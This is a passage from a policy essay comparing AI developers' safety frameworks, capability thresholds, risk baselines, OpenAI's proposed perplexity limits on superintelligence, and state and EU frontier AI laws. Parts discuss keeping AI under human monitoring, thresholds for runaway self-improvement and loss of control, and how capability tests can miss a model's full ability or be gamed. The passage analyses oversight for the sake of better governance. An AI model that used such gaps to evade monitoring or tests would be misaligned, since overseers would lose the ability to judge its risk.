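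OpenAI's April 2025 clause sets more conditions. OpenAI must announce the change, confirm that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but that condition sets only a relative minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rate 2, OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet it. If every other company adopted the same clause, one careless developer could pull them all down to just above its own level. Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

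OpenAI's framework also lets competitors' conduct influence a decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The group must still find that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but OpenAI does not have to announce how much weight the group gave to competitors or show that its own safeguards are stronger than theirs.

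*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows some dependence of this kind.

Google DeepMind kept the most discretion over its own commitments. It said in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless developers apply them widely. For example, strong protection for Google's weights does much less to keep a capability from thieves if they can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. Google DeepMind described these safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say what would trigger a change, whether it would announce one, or how far it might weaken its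 safeguards.

These clauses can give B less reason to release first. If B knows that A will quickly match an early release, it can expect to earn 7 only briefly before both fall to 2. But the threat works only if B would mind losing A's restraint, and a developer that is already behind or that gives its models away may not.

### Measuring risk against the past or the present

A company that relaxes its safety requirements because others have is using a marginal-risk baseline, which moves with every release. OpenAI's written thresholds mostly use fixed baselines. Its baseline for biology is from 2021, and its baseline for self-improvement is either the productivity of its own researchers or the pace of AI progress in 2024.

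A moving baseline can drift upwards even if every company obeys the rule. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 per cent, and a developer may release a model if it raises the current chance by no more than a tenth.

| Models released | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Total increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1.61% | 61% |
| 10 | 2.59% | 159% |
| 20 | 6.73% | 573% |

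All twenty models pass. If the rule instead capped the total increase at 50 per cent of the original level, the fourth model would pass, at 1.46 per cent, and the fifth would fail.

A moving baseline also lets the least careful company decide what every other company may do. If it publishes the weights of a model that helps novices make pathogens, the next company can accurately report that its own model adds very little risk. That argument is reasonable, because withholding help that anyone can download protects few people. If a hundred groups want such help and ninety can already use the open model, the second company can stop at most ten of them by restricting its own.

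A fixed baseline disadvantages a careful developer much less if all its competitors have to use the same one. This is a good argument for a common baseline, even if companies keep setting their own thresholds. It also helps if companies report the overall danger alongside their own share of it, as Anthropic must in its Risk Reports.

### OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but argued that people must also preserve their control over the future.

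*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for developers to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

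Most company thresholds refer to a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon. OpenAI's proposed limit would apply to general ability, so it could stop a model that is dangerous in a way nobody has listed. Altman and Brockman want this because they think humans could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They also want common standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and they mention what OpenAI lost by pausing in September.

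A limit on general ability needs a measure of general ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had made the case for it a week earlier as the company's chief scientist. During its initial training, or pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. If it gives the correct token probability pᵢ at each of n positions, its average loss and its perplexity are

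L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss. Better predictions lower perplexity. Stanciuc reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. These figures are the logarithm of perplexity (L above), because perplexity itself cannot be less than 1.

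Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as a basis for limits because it would reflect efficiency gains made in pretraining. Much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, according to a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A limit on compute would miss those gains. Cotra, also at METR, calls perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

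Such a limit would miss much of what happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from further training and from models that reason before they answer. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's score, it might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

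Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Companies split text into tokens in different ways, and a model that predicts longer tokens makes fewer but harder guesses. The training data and the test text also affect the result. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because the company tested its models on its own internal code. Mowshowitz suggests at first comparing models only within each company's family. This would show how fast each company is moving but could not support a single limit for all of them.

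Choosing the number is also a problem. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Until someone can, a perplexity limit will be a poor guide to whether people can still monitor the model, which is what OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on.

OpenAI gives no figure for the first limit and no date for it to take effect. It also does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. In the two-company example, both companies would have agreed to wait but would face no penalty for releasing, so each could still raise its earnings from 5 to 7 by doing so. Publishing the scores was useful, however, because it gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, and companies can't keep to a common limit unless they can see one another's progress.

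### How other developers have responded

Anthropic also wants common limits but proposes to set them by law. A few hours before OpenAI published its proposal, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. Altman and Brockman did not mention a role for government. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations to perplexity but has not named a specific measure. He urged Anthropic and Google to publish their perplexity scores.

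Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule of its own. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The restriction is small, but it sets a specific period, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check whether Anthropic complied. Other developers could adopt the rule without first agreeing on how to measure intelligence.

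The industry had been moving towards common standards for several months. Anterola and colleagues proposed their method for common thresholds in July. By the middle of that month, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a plan for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and complementary national and international standards.

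On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has presented shared limits on perplexity as a way to further the accord's goals.

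### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI still leave companies to set their own capability thresholds. The European Union comes closest to dictating how companies set them. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the public across the Union. The EU's Code of Practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply.

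A company that signs the Code's chapter on safety and security must define risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be measurable and based on capability, although the company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, justify that method and include a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

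The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but developers that do not sign must comply with the Act in some other way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act. It can also require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It sets how severe the harm must be, but each company chooses what level of capability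 counts as dangerous and how much risk to accept.

SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to violate its own published framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law. Violations also include failing to publish a framework, failing to report a serious incident, and making some false or misleading statements about risk. A company may weaken its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

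New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows the same pattern. It covers large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The legislature originally passed a stronger bill that would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have set a legal limit on risk, though a vague one. The governor negotiated amendments that removed it and brought the law closer to California's.

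Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois, too, lets companies write their own frameworks, but annual audits could reveal that a company has departed from its framework before an accident does.

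These laws address only part of the collective-action problem. In the two-company example, a penalty had to exceed $2 billion to make waiting worthwhile, and a $1 million fine is one two-thousandth of that. Lawsuits and bad publicity could add to the cost of a breach in California or New York. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of $100 billion up to $3 billion, but the fine would be for failing in its legal duties, which mostly concern assessing and managing risk. If one developer set a lax threshold and justified it well enough, its stricter competitors would still lose business.

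Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", although they had seemed to be all that was possible.

### Objections to common rules

One objection is that lawmakers would turn today's guesses into rules that are slow to change. Amodei notes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could change beyond recognition. Correcting a mistake might take Congress just as long. A perplexity limit written into law in 2023 could have stayed in force through years when most progress came from methods other than reducing perplexity.

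Lawmakers can reduce this problem by putting the duty in the statute and the technical details in a document that experts can revise, as the EU did with its Code. OpenAI's limits would also change over time. But every revision gives companies a chance to lobby for a weaker standard, and they know more about their models than the officials judging their arguments.

A legal minimum may also become the most that any company does. California's approach could encourage this, because a company that makes a precise and ambitious promise gives the attorney general more to enforce, so its lawyers may advise it to promise less. The duty to justify changes publicly makes it harder to weaken an existing framework unnoticed, but does little about a framework that was vague from the start. The EU's requirement for measurable tiers is a better safeguard against vagueness.

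Congress could also cap requirements directly by passing a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws. Amodei argues that any federal bill should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that operate nationwide would then face several sets of rules, which is a drawback, although the California and New York laws already overlap considerably.

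Some critics suspect that leading companies want regulation to protect their position, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic faces this charge. It is more persuasive for audits and paperwork, which cost a small developer more in proportion to its revenue. That is one reason for the $500 million cut-off in New York. The charge is less persuasive for a cap on capability, which would bind the most advanced companies first and give the others time to catch up.

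Federal politics is the most immediate obstacle in the United States. Huamani and Chan write that the White House does not want the country to lose its advantage over China. In the conservative magazine National Review, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". But the administration's position may change. At the time of the September accord, the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon, and calls for new restrictions are growing. Meanwhile, state and European laws already apply to the largest American developers.

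Supporters of an American law still have to answer the point about China. If the law slows American companies and Chinese developers continue, the two countries are in the same position as A and B. Amodei proposes to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant to preserve the American lead, since a country that is well ahead can slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. How long the United States could slow down depends on the size of its lead and on whether the controls work.

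## Whether the wording is precise enough to use

California makes large developers follow their own frameworks, so a court there may have to decide what a company meant by "many" or "severe". The company's staff have to interpret the same words sooner, when they have test results and a release date. If the wording lets them conclude either that the results cross a threshold or that they don't, the company has decided very little in advance.

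### What a usable threshold contains

A threshold has to specify the task that makes a model dangerous. METR quotes the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, as calling for strict measures when a model's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats". That description covers both a model that can write a convincing phishing email and one that can shut down a power grid.

The wording should also specify who the model helps. Microsoft does this in its levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For a known weapon, some help to someone with a PhD in the field puts a model at Medium. Meaningful uplift to someone with a science or engineering education makes it High, and much lower barriers for a low-skilled person make it Critical. Without these descriptions, one team could run its trial with experts and another with novices, and they could put the same model at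 different levels without either making a mistake.

Without a baseline, assessors cannot separate the model's help from what attackers could already do. Even a stated baseline can become hard to use. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI, but ordinary search engines and programming tools now have it built in. Anyone running a trial would have to remove those tools from the comparison group.

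The scale of harm matters because "severe" can cover a wide range, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, also covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The two documents define the top level of cyber capability in almost the same words, yet an attack costing $5 billion would count as severe under the *Frontier Governance Framework* and fall far short under the *Preparedness Framework*.

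A threshold also needs a test, a date for running it and a result that counts as crossing the threshold. The date matters because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy. Anthropic later reported replacing them with an evaluation it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first.

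A framework should specify beforehand how to treat an unclear result. OpenAI writes in its governance framework that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. It presents this as an example of its caution, not a rule, so it could treat the next unclear result differently without breaking a commitment.

The last elements to specify are who decides, what the response is and when it is due. Google DeepMind leaves the decision on residual risk to "the appropriate governance function", which doesn't tell outsiders whom to ask for reasons. The company xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", a phrase that on its own commits it to nothing. Deadlines are easy to leave out, but without one, a company that promises strong safeguards could release a model in March, add the safeguards in June and say that it had kept its word.

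### The cyber thresholds side by side

The table applies this list to the cyber wording of three leading developers, using OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026), and the category in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues. A hardened system is one that its owners have made difficult to attack. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

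| Element | OpenAI's High | OpenAI's Critical | Google DeepMind's CCL | Anthropic's deferred category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" flaws | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | "High impact cyber attacks" | "Sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", with three examples |
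| Person helped | None named | None named; the model does the technical work itself | None named | None named |
| Baseline | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date | None | A world without generative AI | None |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Same as High | "Severe scale", with no figure in the threshold | "Serious risks" |
| Test and date | None in the definition | None in the definition | None in the definition | None in the definition |
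| Unclear result | OpenAI has counted some as crossings | Same as High | Further analysis and judgement | No rule for this category |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Same as High | "Appropriate governance function" | No threshold to decide on |
| Response | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A recommended security level, other safeguards and a safety case | "Not clear at present" |
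| Deadline | Before release, or before large-scale internal use for misalignment | On reaching the level | Before external release | None |

Anthropic listed the danger but wrote that it did not yet know where to set the threshold or what response it should trigger. It removed the category in version 3.0 without settling either point. The entry was therefore never a threshold, but Anthropic was candid about that and clearly made no promise.

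OpenAI gives the most detail about the task, and Google DeepMind is the only one of the three companies to state a baseline for cyber. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's CCL describe roughly the same harm. But OpenAI's level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow, so a model could reach High but remain below the CCL. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level at the other two.

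In its governance framework, OpenAI fills one gap by specifying who a High-level model would help, namely small organisations. It also gives examples of campaigns, including long, stealthy ones and short, aggressive ones. It calls its tiers "measurable thresholds", which the European Code of Practice requires, but none of the cyber tiers contains a number.

The wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, after finding it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

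### How two honest assessors can disagree

Suppose a model with access to hacking tools attacks twenty critical systems and produces working zero-day exploits for six. All six had the latest security updates, but only two also had a security team watching for intruders. One assessor thinks an updated system is hardened and six is many, so they rate the model at Critical. Another thinks a hardened system needs active defenders, so they count only two successes, decide that two is not many, and rate the model below Critical. OpenAI would have to halt development under the first reading but could continue under the second.

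OpenAI's requirement that a model produce exploits of "all severity levels" is also imprecise. It probably means that the model must be able to produce the most severe exploits, but taken literally, it would exclude a model that found only the most dangerous flaws and missed the minor ones.

The High threshold has already produced this kind of disagreement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the threshold "pretty vague" and objects that it requires automation, when AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. But OpenAI wrote that a model removes bottlenecks "including by automating" operations, so automation could be only one way to meet the threshold. If a model let each hacker do the work of twenty people but still needed the hacker at every stage, it would meet the threshold if automation is only an example, but not if automation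 is required.

Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack by one in a thousand. The additional expected harm is

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million a year

One assessor reads the phrase as a limit on the total added harm and decides that $200 million is not severe. Another reads it as referring to the size of the attack, and $200 billion is certainly severe. The term "sufficient uplift" does not settle the disagreement, because uplift is sufficient if it leads to additional harm at severe scale, which is what they disagree about.

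Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If the wording is loose, a developer judging its own model can choose the more convenient reading without being dishonest.

### From an entry-level researcher to two years of progress in one

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research several times, usually to make it clearer. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 for models that could significantly advance AI development, and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model reached the lower level if it could "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

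Because entry-level researchers exist, a tester could check the lower level by giving a new recruit and a model the same month of work and comparing the results. The word "fully" was harder to apply. A model might write all the code and run all the experiments but fail to notice that a project was no longer worth doing, and assessors could disagree about whether that judgement was part of an entry-level job. Anthropic struggled to rule out this level for Claude Opus 4.6.

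Version 3.0 changed the test to whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers soon pointed out that this could mean doubling the speed of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, five weeks later, Anthropic chose the first meaning and gave an example. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, AI improves by a factor of

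3 × 3 = 9

in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, or 9 × 9 = 81.

The choice between the two meanings makes a large difference. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, their algorithms improve twice as fast as a result, and the growth in computing power stays the same. The yearly improvement is then

3 × 3² = 27

A 27-fold gain is one and a half years of normal progress, because 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27. To reach 81 without extra computing power, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Anthropic adds that doubling the research effort may not double progress, so the real difference could be even larger.

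In version 3.1, the speed condition was progress twice as fast as Anthropic would expect if AI had not contributed significantly to the research. In version 3.4, from July, Anthropic also required progress to be twice as fast as the fastest pace it had observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose that earlier pace was 10 units a year, that progress without AI would now have slowed to 6, and that actual progress is 12. That would meet the speed condition in version 3.1, since 12 is twice 6, but version 3.4 would require 20.

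Anthropic made the change because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and in this example AI is mostly making up for a slowdown. But the change also makes the threshold harder to cross, as does a smaller edit. Anthropic used to ask whether the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration and now asks whether this "seems likely". The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

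The new wording is easier to test in some ways. It contains a number, and the comparison added in July uses a pace that Anthropic has recorded. Another way to reach the threshold is also fairly concrete, because it requires models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

In other ways the threshold has become harder to test. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have improved without AI's help, and the definition refers to "aggregate capabilities" without naming an index to measure them. The ratio of 2.7 that Anterola and colleagues calculated for April and METR's 1.97 for July may not measure quite the same thing. A result of 1.97 against a limit of 2 also means little unless assessors know the margin of error.

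Testers could check a single model against the old threshold before its release. Acceleration shows up in a company's results only after staff have used a model for some time. Anthropic avoided this delay in November by relying on a forecast. It had told investors in its previous filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner reports. Letting forecasts count allows an early warning, but outsiders cannot check a forecast until later.

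OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement avoids some of these problems. One way for a model to reach it is to cause an improvement as large as that from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and to sustain that pace for several months. Assessors would not have to imagine a world in which AI had made no contribution, but they would still have to judge whether two improvements were equally large, and "several months" could mean three or eight.

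### What the comparisons of frameworks measured

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how vague the frameworks are. They applied 65 weighted criteria to each of twelve frameworks, making 780 judgements. For each one, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can see where it lost marks.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best scorer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The criteria fall into four groups.

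| Group of criteria | Median score | Score with every competitor's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The last group covers limits on risk and the thresholds that follow from them. Combining the best wording from all twelve companies would still score only 39 per cent in this group, so companies cannot solve the problem by copying one another. They could do so in governance, where Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, while half or more of the companies scored zero. The study also found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development, and it was often unclear who had the final say.

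The percentages are harder to interpret than the quotations. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, and they list subjective scoring as a limitation. A company with exact thresholds and no internal audit could get the same total as one with vague thresholds and good audits. A framework may also describe careful practices that the company does not follow, or omit some that it does. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1, so the 34 per cent score applies to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

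METR's counts of thresholds and halting conditions show only whether each framework contains a given element. All twelve frameworks had some form of accountability, but only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full ability in tests. Nine had capability thresholds, while Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none. The passages METR prints vary a great deal. G42's line about facilitating cybersecurity threats counts as a threshold, as do OpenAI's two detailed levels. The number of companies with a usable threshold is therefore probably lower than nine.

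Some of METR's counts are also out of date. They include version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which promised to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Whether that still counts as a condition for halting development depends on how strictly one reads it.

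The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covers a much wider range of practices. Stelling and colleagues describe an earlier edition with 33 indicators in six areas. Because so much else contributes to a company's overall grade, the grade reveals little about its thresholds. The 2026 index is more useful here for showing that four of its nine developers had no published framework.

None of these three comparisons measures vagueness directly. A study could do so by giving twenty assessors the same threshold and the same test results and recording how often they agreed.

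### One threshold rewritten

Google DeepMind's cyber CCL is a good candidate for rewriting because it is short and still in use. The company kept the wording when it revised its framework in April 2026. All figures in the last column are illustrative.

| Element | Current wording or practice | Possible rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "High impact cyber attacks" | Take control of the main servers in a simulated company network that has current security updates and an active security team |
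| Person helped | None named | Someone with ordinary IT training, who gives the model a goal but no technical advice |
| Baseline | No generative AI | The same person with the tools of 1 January 2022, who succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 100 |
| Scale of harm | "Severe scale" | More than $1 billion a year in added expected damage |
| Test and date | None in the definition | 50 attempts, each with 100 million tokens, in the 30 days before release and every six months afterwards |
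| Result that counts | "Sufficient uplift" | Five or more successes mean that the model has crossed, and none means that it passes this test |
| Unclear result | Further analysis and judgement | One to four successes count as crossing until an outside assessor finds otherwise |
| Who decides | "Appropriate governance function" | A named executive, whom the outside assessor can overrule if the finding is "not crossed" |
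| Response | Recommended security level, other safeguards and a safety case | The same security level, with access only for vetted defenders until the outside assessor accepts the safety case |
| Deadline | Before external release | Before release, or within 48 hours if the model is already public |

The wording should state how many attempts the model gets, because that affects how often tests will miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row (0.9¹⁰) and about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing fifty (0.9⁵⁰). A company that promised only to "test for" the ability could choose ten attempts and often miss it.

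Two assessors could now run the same test and would usually reach the same answer. They might still disagree about whether the threshold is in the right place, because it is hard to say what success rate on a simulated network corresponds to $1 billion of real-world damage. With the inputs of Anterola and colleagues, the highest acceptable rate for one kind of ransomware attack ranged from 2.5 to 25 per cent, depending on the total cost of cybercrime. The rewrite sets the threshold at 10 per cent, a choice within that range. But an outsider can see that choice and argue for a lower figure, which is difficult to do with "sufficient uplift".

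### The case for loose wording

Developers have reasons to avoid this much detail. In the passage METR quotes, Microsoft argues that its qualitative thresholds "offer important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

Anthropic's early experience gives this argument some support. Its first policy set a fixed safety buffer, meant to catch a dangerous ability before a model's effective training compute grew sixfold. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, and its methods could not give confident predictions about it anyway. Its three-month testing rule led teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. The policy also set a fairly specific threshold that required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had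 first described, did not justify those safeguards.

These are good reasons to put an expiry date on a test, but weaker reasons to leave the test out. A company can keep its description of the danger stable and put the current test in an annex that it revises every six months. When it changes the test, it can run the old and new versions on the same model and publish both results, so that readers can see whether the new test was easier to pass.

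Companies can also game exact tests. A company that knows the cutoff might train away the particular skill being tested while leaving the model just as dangerous elsewhere, or it might release a version that scores just below the cutoff. If an outside body keeps the test questions private and changes them, training away only the tested skill becomes harder. The rewritten threshold's rule for unclear results addresses scores just below the cutoff, because a model with four successes does not pass automatically. Loose wording offers little protection against either tactic, since a company with full discretion doesn't need to game the test.

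The case for secrecy is stronger in some areas than in others. A detailed list of the laboratory steps that a model must master would help someone planning a biological attack. OpenAI says that researchers cannot fully study the danger of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. But the secret part is the content of the test, and a company can publish the rest without teaching anyone how to make a weapon. This includes who the model helps, the baseline, the scale of harm, the pass mark, who decides and the deadline. The company can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the hidden test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the questions.

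The most serious objection to precise wording is that it may be too narrow. A model could fail the simulated attack fifty times and still be dangerous in a way nobody tested, and staff who see a clear pass may stop looking. A company can reduce this problem by using the test to trigger the response but not to declare the model safe. Five successes would require safeguards regardless of anyone's opinion, while a model with no successes would still need a broader assessment.

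By contrast, a low score on OpenAI's automated tests can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI makes the final finding through "a holistic judgment". This makes sense when the tests are only rough measures of the real danger. It also means that OpenAI relies most on judgement after a worrying result, when the commercial pressure to find an innocent explanation is greatest.

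## Whether tests can show that a threshold has been crossed

A high score on OpenAI's automated tests leads only to a judgement about whether a threshold has been crossed, because the tests don't measure the danger directly. Developers can't safely find out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen by letting them try. They test something safer and infer the danger from the results, and that inference can fail at any step.

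### From a danger to a finding

The inference starts from a threat scenario, such as a novice making a known pathogen. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* also estimates the harm in each scenario, although these estimates are highly uncertain.

Testers then choose a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for part of the scenario. For example, a model that guides people with little laboratory experience must be able to find their mistakes. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists several of OpenAI's proxies for this skill. In one, the model troubleshoots written protocols. Another covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up at the bench and rarely write down. A third, TroubleshootingBench, uses errors based on real laboratory experience.

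Staff compare the score from the model's answers with a cutoff, which may be an alert threshold set below the dangerous level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, similarly uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. Finally, people weigh the score with other evidence and reach a conclusion. For Google DeepMind (2025), this step includes an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable.

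| Step | Biological example (invented figures) | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A novice makes a known pathogen | Real attackers take a route that nobody considered |
| Proxy task | Finding the error in a laboratory protocol | The task omits the practical work that defeats most novices |
| Score | 60 per cent correct | Testers do not draw out the model's full ability |
| Alert threshold | 50 per cent correct | The cutoff leaves too little time to prepare |
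| Finding | Staff treat the model as dangerous | Staff choose the most convenient reading of mixed results |

### Passing and failing a proxy

As Karnofsky pointed out, a model that fails a test of a skill needed for a dangerous ability probably lacks that ability. Passing is much weaker evidence that the model has the ability, because a model that can answer basic virology questions may still be no help to a novice who can't do the lab work.

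Proxies become less useful as models improve. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is dangerous. Of dangerous models, 95 per cent would pass the test, and of harmless ones, 10 per cent would. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 70 per cent

Two years later, models have improved so much in general that 80 per cent of harmless ones pass too. A pass now raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20 to 23 per cent. The test is saturated, meaning nearly every new model does well on it, so developers can no longer use it to tell models apart.

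SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, gave an unreleased OpenAI model the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods with both beneficial and harmful uses. SecureBio found that the model answered 52 per cent of the questions correctly and outscored every human expert who took the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. The test can still record progress, since nearly half the answers were wrong, but once a model has beaten all the experts, a comparison with them cannot show how much further the next model has gone.

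The result also leaves open whether the threshold has been crossed, because OpenAI's High level for biology concerns what a novice could do with a model's help. A model may know more than any virologist, but a novice may ask it the wrong question or be unable to act on a correct answer.

### Low scores from capable models

Testers can get a low score from a dangerous model by testing it badly. One common mistake is to allow it only one attempt at each problem. If a model solves a problem in 20 per cent of attempts, it will solve it at least once in five attempts 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can recognise a correct solution, which for computer code may only require running it.

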